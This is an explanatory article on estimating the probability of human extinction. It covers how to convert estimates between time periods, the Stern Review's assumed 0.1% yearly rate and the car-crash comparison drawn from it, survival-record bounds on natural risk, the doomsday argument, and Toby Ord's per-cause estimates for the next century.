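# How likely is human extinction in the coming decades, and what would a 10% estimate imply?

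## What a "10% chance of extinction" says, and over what period

Human extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot continue. Researchers use the term natural risk for the danger from causes that humans do not create, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Most people who study the subject now worry far more about dangers that humans do create, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). A small academic field called existential risk studies examines how likely any of these dangers is to end the species.

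Estimates of extinction risk are often quoted without the details needed to compare them. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, records that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger is the head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, where his field is making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Others give about 10% for a whole century. If the risk is steady, the chance of extinction in any one year is about ten times higher under Hubinger's estimate.

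### The event, the horizon, the cause and the conditions

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity (researchers often set the threshold at 10%) but not everyone. A nuclear war whose smoke ruined harvests and starved a billion people would qualify, though the survivors might still rebuild. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A collapse would qualify if it left a few million survivors whose descendants never rebuilt cities or recovered science. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. For example, people could live comfortably under AI systems that make every important decision and that nobody can overrule. This could happen without any deaths, so disempowerment can be an existential catastrophe without being a global catastrophe.

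Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish these outcomes because extinction needs its own argument. People live scattered across the globe in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention and adaptation would fail and why no isolated group would survive. Evidence that a disaster would be enormous is not enough to show this.

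Changing the threshold can change an estimate more than threefold. In 2022 a forecasting tournament on existential risk put the same questions to specialists and to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall of the population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history meets even the catastrophe threshold. By its figures, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers reported that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction by then. The informal term p(doom), a person's probability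 that AI causes an existential catastrophe, leaves the threshold unclear because speakers define "doom" differently and some include disempowerment.

An estimate also needs a horizon, the period it covers. Humanity is bound to die out some day, so the probability of extinction with no time limit is 100%, which is not a useful estimate. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves gives that inevitability as the first reason not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction.

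Estimates also differ in which causes they cover. Some cover all causes, some cover AI alone, and some cover non-AI risk, which means extinction risk from every other cause, natural or human-made. These causes can be hard to separate. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, note that most studies consider threats one at a time, whereas a global catastrophe tends to combine a triggering event with a collapse that spreads the damage and a failure to respond. If a war wrecked the health system and a plague then killed the survivors, two estimators could attribute the same extinction to different causes.

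The condition that speakers most often leave out is what people do about the danger. Beard and colleagues read estimates as assuming "business as usual", with people guarding against a risk about as much as they did when someone assessed it. They suspect that this usually overstates the danger, because it leaves out new technology and better government, though economic growth can also make the world more fragile. The size of the effect shows in a study of nearer-term harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI over five years, under two scenarios. If organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from 18 of the 24. If they adopted pragmatic safeguards, the number fell to five. ("Catastrophic" there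 could mean as little as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses, a bar that COVID-19 cleared several times over.)

A complete version of the claim might therefore be that the human population has a 10% chance of falling below 5,000 by 2126, from any cause, if people keep guarding against these dangers about as much as they do today.

### Probability for something that can happen only once

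A figure for the probability of human extinction is nearly always a statement of someone's confidence that it will happen. Someone who says 10% is about as confident of extinction as of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten balls. The figure can't be an observed frequency, because the century happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes confidence from two other meanings of "probability": how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, and a physical feature of the world, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay.

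For ordinary events, you can check whether people mean the probability they give by offering them a bet. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Beard and colleagues report that Metaculus, a forecasting site, has to ask users to answer its question on human extinction by 2100 in good faith.

What remains is consistency. Probabilities have to obey a few rules: none is below zero, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to one, and the chance that one or other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their chances. These rules catch real mistakes. A person who gives 5% to extinction this decade and 3% to the death of at least a tenth of humanity this decade has gone wrong, since extinction would kill that tenth too. The probability by 2100 cannot be lower than the probability by 2050. Conditional estimates, which are probabilities given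 that something else happens, have to fit as well:

$$P(\text{A and B}) = P(\text{B}) \times P(\text{A given B})$$

If superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) has a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it arrives, the chance of extinction by that route is 10%.

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) found that 5 of 157 forecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at exactly 0. They were probably rounding. Taken literally, an estimate of zero means that no evidence could ever raise it, because Bayes' rule, the usual rule for revising beliefs, multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence.

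Consistency is a weak test, though, because one person can hold 0.1% and another 60%, and both can be consistent. To choose between them, we have to look at their forecasts on related questions that can be checked, such as whether a country uses a nuclear weapon, how fast AI improves, or how close the next large asteroid passes. Someone who does well on those deserves some trust about extinction, but it is unclear how much. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' accuracy fell markedly when they had to look more than twelve months ahead, and that there is no obvious way to tell how success at short-range prediction relates to success at long-range prediction.

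### From a total to a yearly risk

The annual hazard is the chance that extinction happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it $h$ and suppose that it stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is $1-h$. To get through $T$ years humanity has to do that $T$ times in a row, so the chance is $(1-h)^T$. If the total risk over the period is $P$, the chance of getting through is also $1-P$. Setting the two equal gives

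$$(1-h)^T = 1-P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = 1-(1-P)^{1/T}$$

If $P$ is 10% and $T$ is 100 years, $h$ is $1-0.9^{0.01}$, or about 0.105% per year (roughly 1 in 950). The table applies the formula to three readings of "10%" and then uses each annual hazard to calculate the cumulative risk.

| "10%" over | Annual hazard | Next 10 years | Next 30 years | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.105% | 1.05% | 3.1% | 10% |
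| 30 years | 0.35% | 3.5% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 10% | 27% | 65% |

So someone who estimates a 10% risk of extinction over a century, spread evenly, should put the risk at about 3.1% for the next thirty years and about 1% for the next ten. Someone who estimates 10% a decade, and expects that rate to continue, should put the risk over the century at 65%. Multiplying 10% by ten decades gives 100%, which is wrong because humanity faces the tenth decade's risk only if it survives the first nine. When the total risk is small, dividing $P$ by $T$ introduces little error.

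Converting estimates to a common period often changes how large they sound. Aird (2020) collected published estimates in a public spreadsheet and converted those that came with a period to probabilities per century. The philosopher John Leslie's estimate of 30% over five centuries becomes 6.9% per century. Willard Wells's 0.3 to 0.4% sounds far smaller, but it is an annual probability, equivalent to almost 30% per century. The best-known annual figure, 0.1% in the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, is equivalent to about 9.5% per century.

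All of this assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time. That assumption is reasonable for asteroids, whose timing doesn't depend on human activity, but it is a poor one for a danger that depends on a single future event. Suppose, using the invented figures from above, that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. Suppose also that it can only arrive between years 20 and 40, with every year in that window equally likely, and that any extinction would follow immediately. The total risk for the century is still 10%, but the risk is zero over the next ten years, 5% over the next thirty, and 10% over the next forty, with none in the sixty years after that. If the window were the coming decade instead, the entire 10% would fall in that decade.

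"10% this century" is thus compatible with anything from 0% to 10% for the next ten years. A ten-year estimate doesn't determine the figure for the century either. Someone who sees a 10% risk this decade from the arrival of a single technology is not committed to 65% over the century, because the technology arrives only once, and if humanity survives its arrival, that danger is mostly over. Safe years also provide less reassurance about this kind of risk. Ten years without an asteroid strike are slight evidence that strikes are rare, whereas ten years without a disaster from a machine that nobody has built yet are evidence of very little. Most serious estimates presumably combine a low, fairly steady risk from some causes with one or more periods of higher risk from others, and few estimators say when they expect those periods.

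### Where the figures come from

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, classified the methods behind them, and informally rated each method. The table shows their ratings for rigour, meaning how well a method uses the limited evidence, and for how well it handles uncertainty.

| Method | What the estimator does | Rigour | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies and simple models | Counts past events and projects the rate, or fits a curve to small events and reads off the large ones | Low | Low |
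| Large physical models | Pushes existing models of climate, epidemics or asteroid orbits to their extremes | High | High |
| Fault trees | Splits a disaster into steps and combines the probability of each | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning | Has experts give figures and reasons, see each other's, and revise | High to medium | Medium |
| Opinion surveys | Pools separate answers without discussion | Medium | Low |
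| Personal judgement | Thinks it over and names a number | Low to medium | Very low |
| Abstract argument | Reasons from humanity's position in its own history | Very low | Very low |

Beard and colleagues strongly criticize counting past events, although it looks like the most objective of these methods. The estimator first has to choose a reference class, the set of cases to treat as comparable, such as all eruptions or only the largest, or all mammals or only early humans. Short records can also miss rare events. If an asteroid of a certain size had a 0.4% chance of striking each year, a century of records would show no strike about two times in three. When the estimator chains steps together, small differences in the inputs multiply. Two analyses of the risk that a laboratory studying modified influenza starts a pandemic used the same simple model, an accidental infection followed by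 a failure to contain it, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Large physical models are the best method in principle, but few researchers in the field have the skills and money to run them, and no such models exist for unprecedented dangers. Researchers therefore often rely on judgement. Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI.

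To improve the quality of estimates based on opinion, Beard and colleagues recommend structured questioning, particularly the Delphi technique. A facilitator collects estimates and reasons from a panel, circulates an anonymous summary, asks people with outlying estimates to explain them, and lets everyone revise, over two or more rounds. Saeri and colleagues used this technique in their study. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with the most senior person, and exchanging reasons reveals when people only seemed to disagree because they had read the question differently. However, whoever picks the panel can bias the result, and some participants will shift their answers towards consensus. As of 2020, nobody had used the technique to estimate the probability of extinction.

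The review by Beard, Rowe and Fox also found that researchers often keep citing figures from badly executed studies when sounder ones exist. For example, one widely cited rate for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most other estimates, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Incentives discourage openness, because authors who admit uncertainty look less credible and those who explain their reasoning give critics something to attack. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (Baum, 2020), a reply to the review, adds that quick and simple calculations are tempting and that their flaws are easy to overlook. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept in their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment*, that easier methods tend to be less rigorous.

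### Pooling many answers

A survey or forecasting tournament combines many answers into one headline number, and the method can affect that number more than who took part. Suppose five people put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 20%. If the last person moves from 80% to 95%, the mean rises to 23% and the median stays at 5%.

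Real answers about extinction are skewed in this way, with many low figures and a long tail of high ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered an earlier survey question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. On Metaculus in July 2019, the median forecast that no humans would be alive in 2100 was 1%, and the mean was 8%. A journalist could accurately report the median or the mean from either source.

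The median and the mean suit different purposes. The median shows what a typical respondent thinks, and a few extreme answers have little effect on it. The mean is the better guide if you have to act and consider each respondent equally likely to be right, because you should then account for the one-in-five chance that the person who said 80% is right. But the mean depends heavily on extreme answers, from people who may have thought no harder than anyone else. Multiplying medians can also mislead. Suppose three people put the chance that superintelligence arrives at 90%, 10% and 50%, and the chance of extinction if it does at 1%, 90% and 50%. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but the three people's own overall estimates are 0.9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

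Combining estimates improves on a single opinion only where their errors are independent, and in this field they mostly are not. Aird warns that many of the people in his spreadsheet had probably seen each other's estimates or talked at length. The copy last updated in May 2020 draws partly on figures that Beard and colleagues had gathered. It keeps conditional estimates on a separate sheet and omits the Stern Review's figure because it was not meant as an estimate. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which describes both collections, advises researchers not to repeat the entries as facts or combine them without first checking how they might interact. One reason it gives is that the entries measure different things. Some give the chance of a hazard, such as a nuclear war, while others also account for how vulnerable people would be to it.

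Eight of the estimates of total risk in Aird's sheet convert to a rate per century. They range from about 1% to 51%, with a mean of 18.2%, but that mean is not an estimate of any one event because the estimates are of different events. The astronomer Martin Rees gave the odds that present civilisation survives to 2100, another author gave a yearly rate of global catastrophe, and Metaculus users answered a question about zero living humans.

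## The Stern Review's 0.1% a year and the evidence of humanity's survival so far

The idea that humanity faces roughly a 10% risk of extinction per century reached newspapers through a report on the economics of climate change. The British government had asked the economist Nicholas Stern to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the harm that warming would do over the following centuries. In calculations published in 2006, his team included a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would die out, a number they had assumed rather than measured.

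### A term in a discount rate

A discount rate is the percentage by which economists mark down a future benefit for each year of waiting. At 5%, £105 next year counts the same as £100 now. Economists do this partly because people will probably be richer later, so an extra pound will do them less good. The other part of the rate, pure time preference, marks down people's wellbeing merely because it comes later. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out that a 5% rate makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives five centuries from now.

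Stern's team saw no good reason to give later generations less weight, with one exception: those generations might never exist. That exception has the same mathematical form as a discount rate. Leigh writes the value of the future as

$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $u(c_t)$ is wellbeing in year $t$, $\rho$ is pure time preference, and $S_t$ equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. $E$ is the average over possible futures. If the annual hazard is a constant $h$, the average of $S_t$ is $e^{-ht}$, so wellbeing in year $t$ gets the weight $e^{-(\rho+h)t}$. Stern's team in effect set $\rho$ to zero and $h$ to 0.1%.

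The term also kept the sums finite. If economists don't discount future wellbeing at all, an endless future has infinite value and they can't compare one policy with another. With $h$ at 0.1%, the whole future counts for as much as 1,000 years at the present level of wellbeing. Any other small positive rate would also have kept the sums finite, but at 0.05% the future would count for as much as 2,000 years. The Review's full discount rate also allows for people growing richer, and it comes to 1.6% if consumption grows by 1.5% a year.

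As a forecast, a constant 0.1% would be a strange one. It gives humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, however careful people become. Over a single century it gives

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

### Five times likelier than a car crash

Ten years after the Review, the non-profit Global Challenges Foundation published *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) at two Oxford groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, traces how the report presented the Review's number. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote in the main text that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. They then gave a full page to a two-sentence summary, in which they called the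 number an "estimate" and concluded that, if it was right, the typical person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

Robinson Meyer based his *Atlantic* article *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* on the comparison, and wrote that the Stern Review had "estimated" the risk. Within days, Geier (2016) told *Fortune* readers in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* that they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

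The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, except for the "five". Meyer put an American's annual chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395, and Geier converted this to a lifetime chance of 1 in 120 (0.83%, which *Fortune* misprinted as 1.2%).

| Period | Extinction at 0.1% a year | Death in a car crash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, American rate | 0.1% | 0.011% | 9.4 |
| 78-year American lifetime | 7.5% | 0.83% | 9 |
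| 100 years, higher crash risk | 9.5% | just under 2% | about 5 |

The last row is a guess at what the authors did. BioEdge's *Existential risk #1*, an early news item, compared the 9.5% with a risk of dying in a crash "below 2%". A risk near 2% over a century means a yearly risk near 0.02%, about twice the American rate, which would make sense if the "typical person" could live anywhere in the world. Other writers redid the calculation and got different answers. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* gives a ratio of at least 9.5.

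Whichever ratio one picks, it compares a frequency that statisticians have counted with a number that economists assumed. A critic made this point in a scathing post on Tumblr. According to Sandman, the Global Priorities Project replied with an "Errata" post that accepted the substance of the criticism and linked to it. The authors also got *The Atlantic* to rewrite its online text. A note above the article now admitted that the earlier version had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". (The note gave the assumption as a .01 chance per year. It should have been .001.)

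Sandman adds that this often happens to numbers from models. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention entered assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a program, which returned 2 to 7.4 million deaths. The media then reported that range as the agency's prediction for a pandemic of human bird flu.

Not all of the criticism was sound. Mehta (2016), in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article*, objected that the authors had taken extinction risk over 100 years, although the average living American has only 43 years left. Mismatched periods would inflate the ratio, but using the same period on both sides fixes this and leaves the American ratio near nine. Mehta instead cut the extinction rate alone, from 0.1% to 0.02%, partly on the ground that the risk from rare events starts low and rises over the century, but a steady yearly risk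 does not rise in this way. Mehta also checked the rate against past events that killed at least 15% of humanity, which nobody else in the dispute would have called extinctions.

The comparison still appeared after it had been corrected. In July 2016 a writer for IEET, a technology think tank, explained that Stern's number was only a useful assumption, but still told readers that they were nearly ten times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car accident. The writer defended this by saying that most scholars who had looked at the evidence gave higher figures. That may be true, but then the claim depends on those scholars' estimates, and the Stern Review gives it no additional support.

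### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

An assumed number could still be right. We can test it by asking how likely humanity would have been to survive this long if the number had always applied. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this approach in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to put an upper limit on the risk from natural causes. It has a great advantage over adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on, because the survival record covers every natural danger, including those nobody has thought of.

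They first considered how long humanity has survived. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and ones found more recently in Morocco are about 315,000 years old but have some more primitive features. The human line split from the Neanderthals' roughly 588,000 years ago, and the genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years.

Next they supposed that the annual hazard from natural causes, $\mu$, has stayed constant. The chance of surviving for $t$ years is then

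$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

which is the continuous version of surviving one year many times in a row. If $\mu$ were 0.1%, as in the Stern Review, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be $e^{-200}$, or about 1 in $10^{87}$. So natural causes can't have been killing off species like ours at anything close to that rate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested which extinction rates are compatible with humanity's survival so far by comparing each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival would have been almost certain. They looked for the rates at which survival was ten, a hundred or a million times less likely than at the baseline. The table shows the ten-times and million-times bounds, and its final column converts the ten-times bound to a risk per century.

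| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk at which survival is 10 times less likely | Annual risk at which survival is a million times less likely | Ten-times bound, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.11% |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.07% |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.04% |
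| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 0.01% |

The bound of 1 in 87,000 a year is fairly weak, because humanity would still have had about a 10% chance of surviving this long at that rate. This doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the true risk is lower, since that also depends on how plausible each rate was before considering the survival record. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving this long would have been one in a million, so the record should convince almost anyone that the true risk is lower, whatever they believed beforehand.

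The calculation doesn't require a constant rate of risk. If the risk varied, the same calculation limits its average. It does require that natural risk today is no higher than it was for our ancestors. That seems a safe assumption for most natural dangers, since a species of billions, spread over every continent and able to eat almost anything, is harder to wipe out than a few scattered bands. The longest record is somewhat less reliable as evidence, because the people at the start of it were not *Homo sapiens*.

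### Only survivors can look back

One objection to treating humanity's survival as evidence of low risk is that only a species that survived long enough could study its own record. Suppose a species like ours always takes 200,000 years to learn to date fossils. Then any species that dates its fossils will find that it has survived for 200,000 years, even if nearly all species like it died out before reaching that point. This is an observer selection effect, in which the sample contains only cases that left somebody to observe them.

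Snyder-Beattie and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second random event to their model, humans becoming able to study their own past, and counting only the histories in which it comes before extinction. In their simplest version, that event has the same chance of happening each year. The correction is small. Even if science would normally take billions of years to appear, the strictest bound for the 200,000-year record rises by a factor of only 1.2, and the ten-times bound by a factor of less than 2.

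For example, suppose that species typically go extinct after about 1,000 years and take about a million years to develop science. Almost all of them would die out before developing it. The few that succeeded would have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years, because the slower ones would already be extinct, so they would look back on a short history. Since humans have a long history, a high extinction rate is still a poor explanation of what we see.

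The objection applies in full again if science could not have arisen early. If science takes a fixed time $\tau$ to arise, the likelihood of the record becomes $e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}$, so only the years after $\tau$ count as evidence. If $\tau$ is close to 200,000 years, almost no evidence is left. The same is true if science needs a long series of unlikely steps. With 16 steps and a natural risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, a 200,000-year record would be about what we should expect, but the chance of science arising within the first 100,000 years would be under 0.02%.

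Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such confidence in a late start unrealistic. They point out that symbolic art and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, while some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago. They argue that if some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of the rest, the whole process might have gone much faster. This evidence is suggestive, but painting and toolmaking are very different from dating fossils, and nobody knows whether the later steps could have come early too.

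Their better defence is the survival record of other mammals and the timing of disasters many millions of years ago. These have little to do with whether humans became scientists, so the selection effect barely affects them. The highest mammal estimate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for one species. The median species in the human family lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million.

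Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years on average, by one estimate, far more often than once in 87,000 years. But an eruption of that size need not threaten the species. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

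All of this is consistent with a natural risk well below 0.1% per century. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper, puts existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, nearly all of it from human-made dangers. He used the survival record only to estimate the very small natural part.

### Dangers that are decades old, or still to come

The bound applies only to risks that have stayed level or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. Applied to those 81 years, the same method rules out only annual risks above about 2.8%, which would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving them. A risk of 2.8% a year would make extinction almost certain within a century or so. Humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving the nuclear age so far at Stern's 0.1% a year and a 99.9% chance at a hundredth of that, so its survival is almost no help in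 judging which rate is closer to the truth. There is no record for technologies that nobody has built yet, and the review *Extinction of the human species* warns that further breakthroughs will probably make still more devastating weapons possible.

Some dangers are partly natural and partly man-made. A disease that once would have died out in one valley can now travel by air, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound is still of some use in these cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who claims a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also believe that modern conditions have made natural disease 14 to 870 times more dangerous, depending on the bound used.

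One in 1,000 is Stern's rate, so the same reasoning applies to it. If the total risk were 0.1% a year, purely natural causes could account for at most about 1% of it under the softer bound for the 200,000-year record, and at most 7% under the strictest. The rest would have to come from things people have made or made worse.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risk exceeds their bounds on natural risk. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end the species, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most conservative bound. The calculation shows that human-made risk could exceed natural risk even if very few nuclear wars would cause extinction. It doesn't measure human-made risk, because the one in a thousand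 is an illustration and Kennedy's odds were an impression.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is meant to cover every cause of extinction, old or new, so it would get round the missing record. It starts from a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all humans who will ever be born. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that both seem equally likely at first. If you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever be born, your chance of having your rank was 1 in 200 billion under the first total and 1 in 200 trillion under the second. Learning your rank therefore shifts the odds from even to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total, which means an earlier end.

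Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, replaced the two possibilities with a continuous range. Simpson treated humanity as one of many civilisations in the universe, a few enormous and most of them small, and derived the probability of each total $N$ for someone of rank $r$:

$$p(N \mid r) = \frac{r}{N^2} \quad \text{for } N \ge r$$

The chance of the total exceeding any given $N$ is therefore $r/N$. With 100 billion past births, there is an even chance that fewer than another 100 billion people will be born. At the present 140 million births a year, that takes about 700 years. Between 2016 and 2100 about 12 billion people would be born, which puts the chance of extinction by then at 12 in 112, or a little under 11%. Simpson also allowed for the number of past births being up to three times higher or lower, and calculated a 13% chance that humanity will go extinct this century.

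Simpson rounds this up to 0.2% a year, though 13% over 84 years is closer to 0.17% a year. Aird's spreadsheet applies the rounded rate to 100 years and so lists the estimate as 18%.

The best-known objection treats you as a random draw from everyone who might have existed, rather than only from those who ever do. If humanity totals 200 trillion, there are a thousand times as many people you could be, so you were a thousand times more likely to exist at all. This exactly cancels the factor favoring the smaller total, and the odds return to even. Philosophers call the principle behind this objection the self-indication assumption.

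Simpson replies that a universe with more observers need not have larger civilisations. It could have a greater number of small ones, which would make a rank like ours far more common. Favouring universes with more observers would then have no bearing on how long humanity in particular will last. This works only if the total number of observers doesn't depend on how big civilisations get, so that bigger civilisations must be fewer. If astronomy instead fixes the number of inhabited planets, bigger civilisations mean more observers, so favouring universes with more observers also favours big civilisations, and the cancellation returns. The second assumption seems at least as natural as the first, so the reply doesn't settle the matter.

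Other critics reject the random draw. Simpson reports that the physicists Hartle and Srednicki held that no observations support the assumption that we are typical. Simpson answers that anyone can check by listing their own traits, such as blood type and country of birth, and will mostly find themselves in the common groups. That is good evidence of being typical among people alive now, but weaker evidence of being typical among people who may never be born, whom we can't compare ourselves with. Simpson asks in return why someone's geographic location should be representative if their place in time is not.

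Critics also point out that the argument would have failed for early humans. Using Simpson's formula, the billionth human ever born would have calculated only a 1% chance that the total would reach 100 billion, which it since has. Simpson accepts such cases, because a forecast made with 99% confidence has to fail for 1% of the people who make it, and the earliest people are that 1%.

Beard and colleagues gave abstract reasoning of this kind their lowest rating for rigour, and Simpson's calculation suggests why. The yearly risk is roughly the number of births per year divided by the number of births so far, or 140 million over 100 billion, which is 0.14%. The result would be the same if nobody had ever built a nuclear weapon, and it would halve if people had half as many children. Simpson mentions this dependence on births as the one optimistic reading of the argument. If people came to live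 almost indefinitely and births became rare, the species could last for a very long time without exceeding the predicted number of people.

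## Toby Ord's one in six for the next hundred years

In March 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book about the dangers that could permanently ruin humanity's future. In a table, he estimates the chance that each will do so within a hundred years, and puts the total at one in six. He based the figures on personal judgement, a method that Beard and colleagues rated low to medium for rigour. But Ord had spent years researching the subject, gave a figure for each cause, and has since explained much of his thinking.

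| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
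| All natural risk (volcanoes, asteroids and so on) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Unaligned AI means AI whose goals differ from the ones people intended. "Other human-made dangers" includes lasting tyranny, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

### What the one in six counts

Ord's one in six is the chance of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, introduced his table as a list of chances of human extinction. Ord then described the total as the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact.

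He also dates a catastrophe from when it becomes unavoidable, which may be long before anyone dies. If greenhouse gases emitted by 2110 made a final collapse in 2300 unavoidable, he would count that catastrophe within his hundred years. So even the extinction part of his one in six isn't quite the chance that everyone will be dead by 2120.

Ord gives low figures for nuclear war and climate change, but he doesn't rule out that they could kill billions of people, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) points out. He puts the chance of a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers at one in 1,000, and a nuclear war of any kind is much more likely than that.

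Ord's figures already allow for people's efforts to protect themselves. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate would be about one in three if humanity mostly kept ignoring these risks. He compared our situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably remove before firing. He expects near misses to frighten people into action as the technologies mature. His one in six therefore depends on politics as well as technology, and anyone who expects a weaker response would put the risk higher. Ord chose to forecast what will happen partly because "business as usual" is hard to define.

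### From evidence to a number

The evidence is best for asteroids. Astronomers think they have found all four asteroids more than 10 kilometres across whose orbits come near Earth's. The chance of one that large hitting Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, but at most a hundredth of that in the next century, because none of the orbits astronomers have plotted leads to Earth. Comets of the same size are about as likely to hit as asteroids, and they are harder to spot and deflect. Even with this evidence, Ord has to guess how many people would survive an impact and whether stored food would help. His estimate for asteroids and comets together is one in a million.

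Much of Ord's one in 1,000 estimate for climate change seems to reflect doubt about the science. He began the book expecting to show that warming couldn't pose much existential risk, and found this harder than he had thought. A paper in *Nature* concluded that no amount of carbon dioxide could make the oceans boil away as they may have done on Venus. But scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which could add about 40°C. It probably can't happen either, but the remaining doubt leaves room for an estimate that small.

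Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his figure for natural ones because weapons designers can make germs deadly on purpose. Evolution makes germs deadlier only so far as that helps them spread. Ord attributes little of the risk to laboratories that modify germs for research, since the germs they produce are only somewhat worse than the wild versions. He worries more about armies, which have the resources to develop such weapons, and about cults that might want to kill everyone.

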